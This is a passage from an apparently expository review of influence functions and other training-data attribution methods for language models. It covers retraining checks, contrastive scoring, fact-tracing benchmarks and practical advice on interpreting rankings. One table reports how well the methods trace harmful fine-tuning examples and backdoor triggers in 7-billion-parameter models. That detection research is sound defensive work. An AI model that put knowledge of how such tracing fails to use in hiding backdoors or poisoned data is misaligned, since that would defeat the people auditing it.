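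Saliency measures the effect of small changes to the input, while influence measures the effect of small changes to the training data. Han and colleagues describe both methods as faithful by construction. If so, it is misleading to say that they "disagree", because they measure the effects of different changes and cannot contradict each other. The expectation that one method's results would predict the other's failed on the inference task.

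### Retraining without the influential examples

Han and colleagues' retraining check tests faithfulness separately from stability. They retrained the model after removing the most supportive 10% of the training examples, a random 10%, the most opposing examples, or those with scores nearest zero. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence, in percentage points, with the ranges as published.

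| Examples removed | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Most opposing | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

Removing the most supportive training examples lowered confidence more than random removal did, by 4.3 points for film reviews and 11.8 for sentence pairs, the task with the less stable rankings. If instability meant that the scores were mostly noise, one would expect a smaller effect for sentence pairs than for film reviews. This is the original paper's best evidence against equating instability with noise.

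Drops in confidence are hard to compare between tasks in percentage points, because the same drop is a larger change in log-odds when the starting confidence is closer to 100%. A fall from 99% to 93% is a change of 2.0 in log-odds, while a fall from 80% to 68.4% is a change of only 0.6. If the sentiment model started out much more confident, its smaller drop in percentage points could be a larger change in log-odds, but the paper does not give the starting confidence.

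Random removal is also a weak control. The most supportive examples usually have the predicted label, so removing 1,000 of them makes that label rarer in the training data, while random removal leaves the balance about the same. Suppose that all 1,000 have the predicted label and that the model fully adjusts to the new balance. With 5,000 reviews of each label, the odds of the predicted label fall by a fifth, which lowers a confidence of 90% to 87.8%. About a third of MNLI examples are entailments, so for a pair predicted to be entailment, the odds fall by 30% and the same 90% confidence drops to 86.3%.

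Label balance could therefore account for about half of the extra fall for film reviews. It probably accounts for less of the fall for sentence pairs, but it would also make that fall look larger than the fall for reviews. Removing 1,000 random examples *with the predicted label* would be a better control.

The retraining check also removes 1,000 examples at once, whereas the published overlap rates cover at most the top 100. Two rankings could share almost all of their top 1,000 examples but none of their top ten. Both would pass the check, but a reader who saw only the top ten of each would think the rankings were unrelated.

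Han and colleagues applied the check only to rankings for unedited inputs. To find out whether a change in the ranking was right, one could retrain the model twice for each input, once without the top examples from the original ranking and once without those from the ranking after the deletion, then test both models on both versions of the input. To be informative, the test should remove only examples that appear in just one of the two lists. If removing each list's examples affects predictions more on the version that list explains, the ranking changed for a good reason. If removing the original list's examples has the larger effect on both versions, the deletion made the explanation worse. With 30 inputs and five seeds, this takes 300 short training runs.

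### Tests in which the relevant data are known

Retraining shows whether a group of examples affected a prediction, but not whether the examples are related to its content. To address this, Sindlinger and colleagues controlled a language model's training data. They took a grammatical phenomenon, such as the agreement in *The boy hurt himself*, removed every sentence they could find that shows it, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They then kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences should be the ones that matter for these test sentences.

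Plain influence on the correct sentence was often not enough to find them. So they also scored the incorrect version, *The boy hurt herself*, and ranked each training sentence $z$ by the difference:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,\text{correct sentence})-I(z,\text{incorrect sentence}).$$

Taking the difference between the two sentences' influence scores largely cancels out what they share, such as the topic and most of the words. For quantifiers after *there* (as in *There are few cars*) and word order in *wh*-questions, the rankings with and without this step were fairly similar. For reflexives like *himself* and for words like *anymore* that usually need a negation, taking the difference was essential. A top-k set for the correct sentence alone can evidently consist mostly of examples that are influential for reasons other than the feature of interest. Such a set might well change little when the word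 that carries that feature is deleted.

The same idea would improve the deletion test. The test already gives two influence scores for every training example, one with the word and one without, so one could rank the examples by the difference, which an overlap rate discards. The examples whose scores fall most when the word is deleted are those whose influence depended most on it. One would first scale both test gradients to the same length and use the same label for both, because otherwise a change in confidence or a flip in the predicted label would dominate the differences.

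The method had mixed success even with the contrast. For the largest model trained on general text, up to 86% of the top ten examples showed the phenomenon for *there* quantifiers, up to 51% for *wh*-questions and negation-dependent words, and 30% for reflexives. Plain word matching with BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, roughly matched the best influence method on *wh*-questions, and did worse on the rest.

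A low hit rate is harder to interpret because many of the misses may have influenced the prediction. For example, *The boy hurt his knee* does not contain a reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that *himself* goes with *boy*.

Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the top ten examples mentioning both parts of a fact, such as *Paris* and *France*. For models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the examples mentioned only one part, and 22% were fragments without a main verb, like *Buenos Aires, October 23.* Scaling every gradient to the same length is the usual remedy for outliers with huge gradients, but Sindlinger and colleagues blame it for the fragments because it gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The experiments used small GPT-2-type models and one random seed per data size.

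Yu and colleagues had tighter control because they invented their facts, so their model could not have learned them from any other text. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same made-up value, and then asked for the value in a format that these documents never used. For each fact, they measured how many of its $N$ documents were among the $N$ highest-ranked.

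With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 per fact, it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% over the same increase. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which are documents in the same format as the question but about a different function, and TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero for every $N$.

If TRAK ranks documents mostly by format, then deleting the function's name from the question should leave the top of the ranking almost unchanged, even though the question no longer has an answer. The ranking would then have a very high overlap rate but be useless as an explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

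Recall in this benchmark measures relevance, which is not quite the same as influence. The distractors are the only documents that use the question's format, so they may have taught the model how to respond to it. If removing them from the training data made the model less confident in the right value, ranking them highly would be partly correct.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how methods combine a document's tokens. The decisive evidence is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document obscures it. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient for each token contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. A training token that the model has learned well therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact in question. This factor affects the ranking only on the training side, where it differs from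 token to token.

They fix the problem by using the gradient of the log-odds, which lacks this factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens. For the plain gradient dot product on one model, counting only the top ten tokens of each document raised recall from 0.01 to 0.30, using the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all settings, the combination added between 35 and 72 percentage points.

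A retraining test on a separate fact-tracing dataset supports using log-odds gradients. Retraining without the top-ranked documents lowered factual accuracy by 8% when standard TRAK ranked them and by 40% when TRAK used log-odds gradients. For EK-FAC, using log-odds gradients and restricting the score to a few tokens raised the drop from 30% to 46%. The token restriction made little difference in this test.

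Yu and colleagues achieved these gains without a better Hessian or a different model. So a poor ranking may reflect a fixable choice in the scoring rather than a limit of gradient-based attribution, and the same could be true of an unstable ranking. But all the questions had one-token answers, and they did not test whether the improved rankings remain stable after small edits to the question.

### Earlier doubts about large models

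The case against influence functions looked stronger in 2024, when Li and colleagues tested whether these functions work on large language models. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and checked whether the top-ranked training example was of the expected kind. The table gives the success rate for Llama 2 in percent. DataInf is a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian, and RepSim is nearest-neighbour search on the model's internal representations.

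| Task | Gradient only | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same grammatical transformation | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Same type of arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Same backdoor trigger, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
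| Same backdoor trigger, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When 20 of 250 training examples are harmful, a random guess is right 8% of the time. A rate of 0.1% is far lower, so the rankings can't have been pure noise, and something must have put benign examples first almost every time. A few benign examples with very large gradients would do this, though Li and colleagues do not test this explanation. In the recovery tests, plain influence functions similarly returned the same outliers for any input.

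They propose three causes. With LoRA, the damped inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so Hessian-based methods reduce to gradient matching. It is also unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints. Finally, they argue that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose above 90% only after fine-tuning on harmful data.

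The argument about parameters is the least convincing of these. An influence score is the dot product of a parameter shift and the test gradient, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. Two shifts of length 0.13 can have very different effects on the model's response to a harmful request.

Later results counter part of the criticism. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, beat plain gradient similarity on all four grammatical phenomena, so the Hessian can be worth approximating. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, which also used LoRA, RepSim performed poorly throughout. It probably did well in 2024 partly because the "right" examples in those tasks were of the same kind as the test input, and similar texts have similar representations. None of the later papers uses improved scores to repeat the tests for harmful data or backdoors, so nothing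 in them overturns the poor results on those tasks.

Retraining gives the most direct answer. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five language models with about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and scored every training sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. They set aside the sentences that show a phenomenon directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained from scratch. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy on new test sentences fell more than it did after removing a random group of the same size. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12.

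The design avoids several weaknesses of the original BERT check. The random sentences matched the influential ones in length and word frequency, and each retrained model had the same starting weights and data order as the model it was compared with. Removing sentences that share many words with the test sentences had a smaller effect, so word matching does not explain the result. Removing a phenomenon's own evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 for removing the evidence for a different phenomenon, so the method cannot have been returning the same generally useful sentences for every input.

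However, these models are far smaller than those of Li and colleagues and were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. The scores also used EK-FAC and a correction for large gradients, neither of which the 2024 tests used.

### What can a user conclude from a ranking?

A single top ten is best treated as a list of examples to investigate. Some of them probably did push the model towards its prediction, and reading them can reveal wrong labels or suspicious patterns. But the list doesn't justify saying that the model made its prediction because of these ten texts, or that the first mattered more than the fifth. Even in experiments built around a known phenomenon, between about three and nine of the ten examples showed it directly. A user who needs to know whether a particular example mattered has to retrain the model without it, probably many times, because the effect of one example is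 usually smaller than the variation between training runs.

Suppose the user then deletes *moving* from the review and eight of the ten examples remain. This could mean that the prediction depended on other words, or that these examples rank high for almost any review. Running the method on a different review with the same predicted label helps distinguish these explanations. If its list also shares eight of the original ten, the overlap after the deletion is uninformative. If it shares one or none, the user can reasonably say that the original list is specific to this review and doesn't depend on *moving*. This still doesn't show that the eight examples affected the prediction.

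Properties that many influential examples share are a better basis for conclusions than individual examples, because they don't depend on any one example's rank. Han and colleagues measured whether the two sentences in influential training pairs had many words in common. The coefficients were nearly identical for HANS inputs that the model labelled as entailment (0.00328) and as non-entailment (0.00330), although opposite labels should bring very different individual examples to the top. The model seems to respond to shared words even when it predicts non-entailment.

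Dai and colleagues found something similar in grammar. The sentences they identified as influential met some or all of the structural conditions for a grammatical phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of matched random sentences. Retraining confirmed that the influential sentences mattered as a group.

A property shared by the top-ranked training examples is notable only if it is less common among all training examples with the same label. For instance, eight of the ten top pairs might repeat words from the premise, but so might 80% of all pairs with that label. Even a property that is more common at the top may only be correlated with what the model used. A user can test whether the model relies on it by removing it from the input, or by retraining without the examples that have it, and checking whether the prediction changes.

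The evidence for properties is also strongest for a model's general behaviour. Dai and colleagues combined 307 to 462 pairs of test sentences into each ranking, which averages out many of the peculiarities of any one sentence. Someone who wants to know why the model misjudged a particular review has only that review's ranking, and needs to check any pattern in it against rankings for similar reviews.
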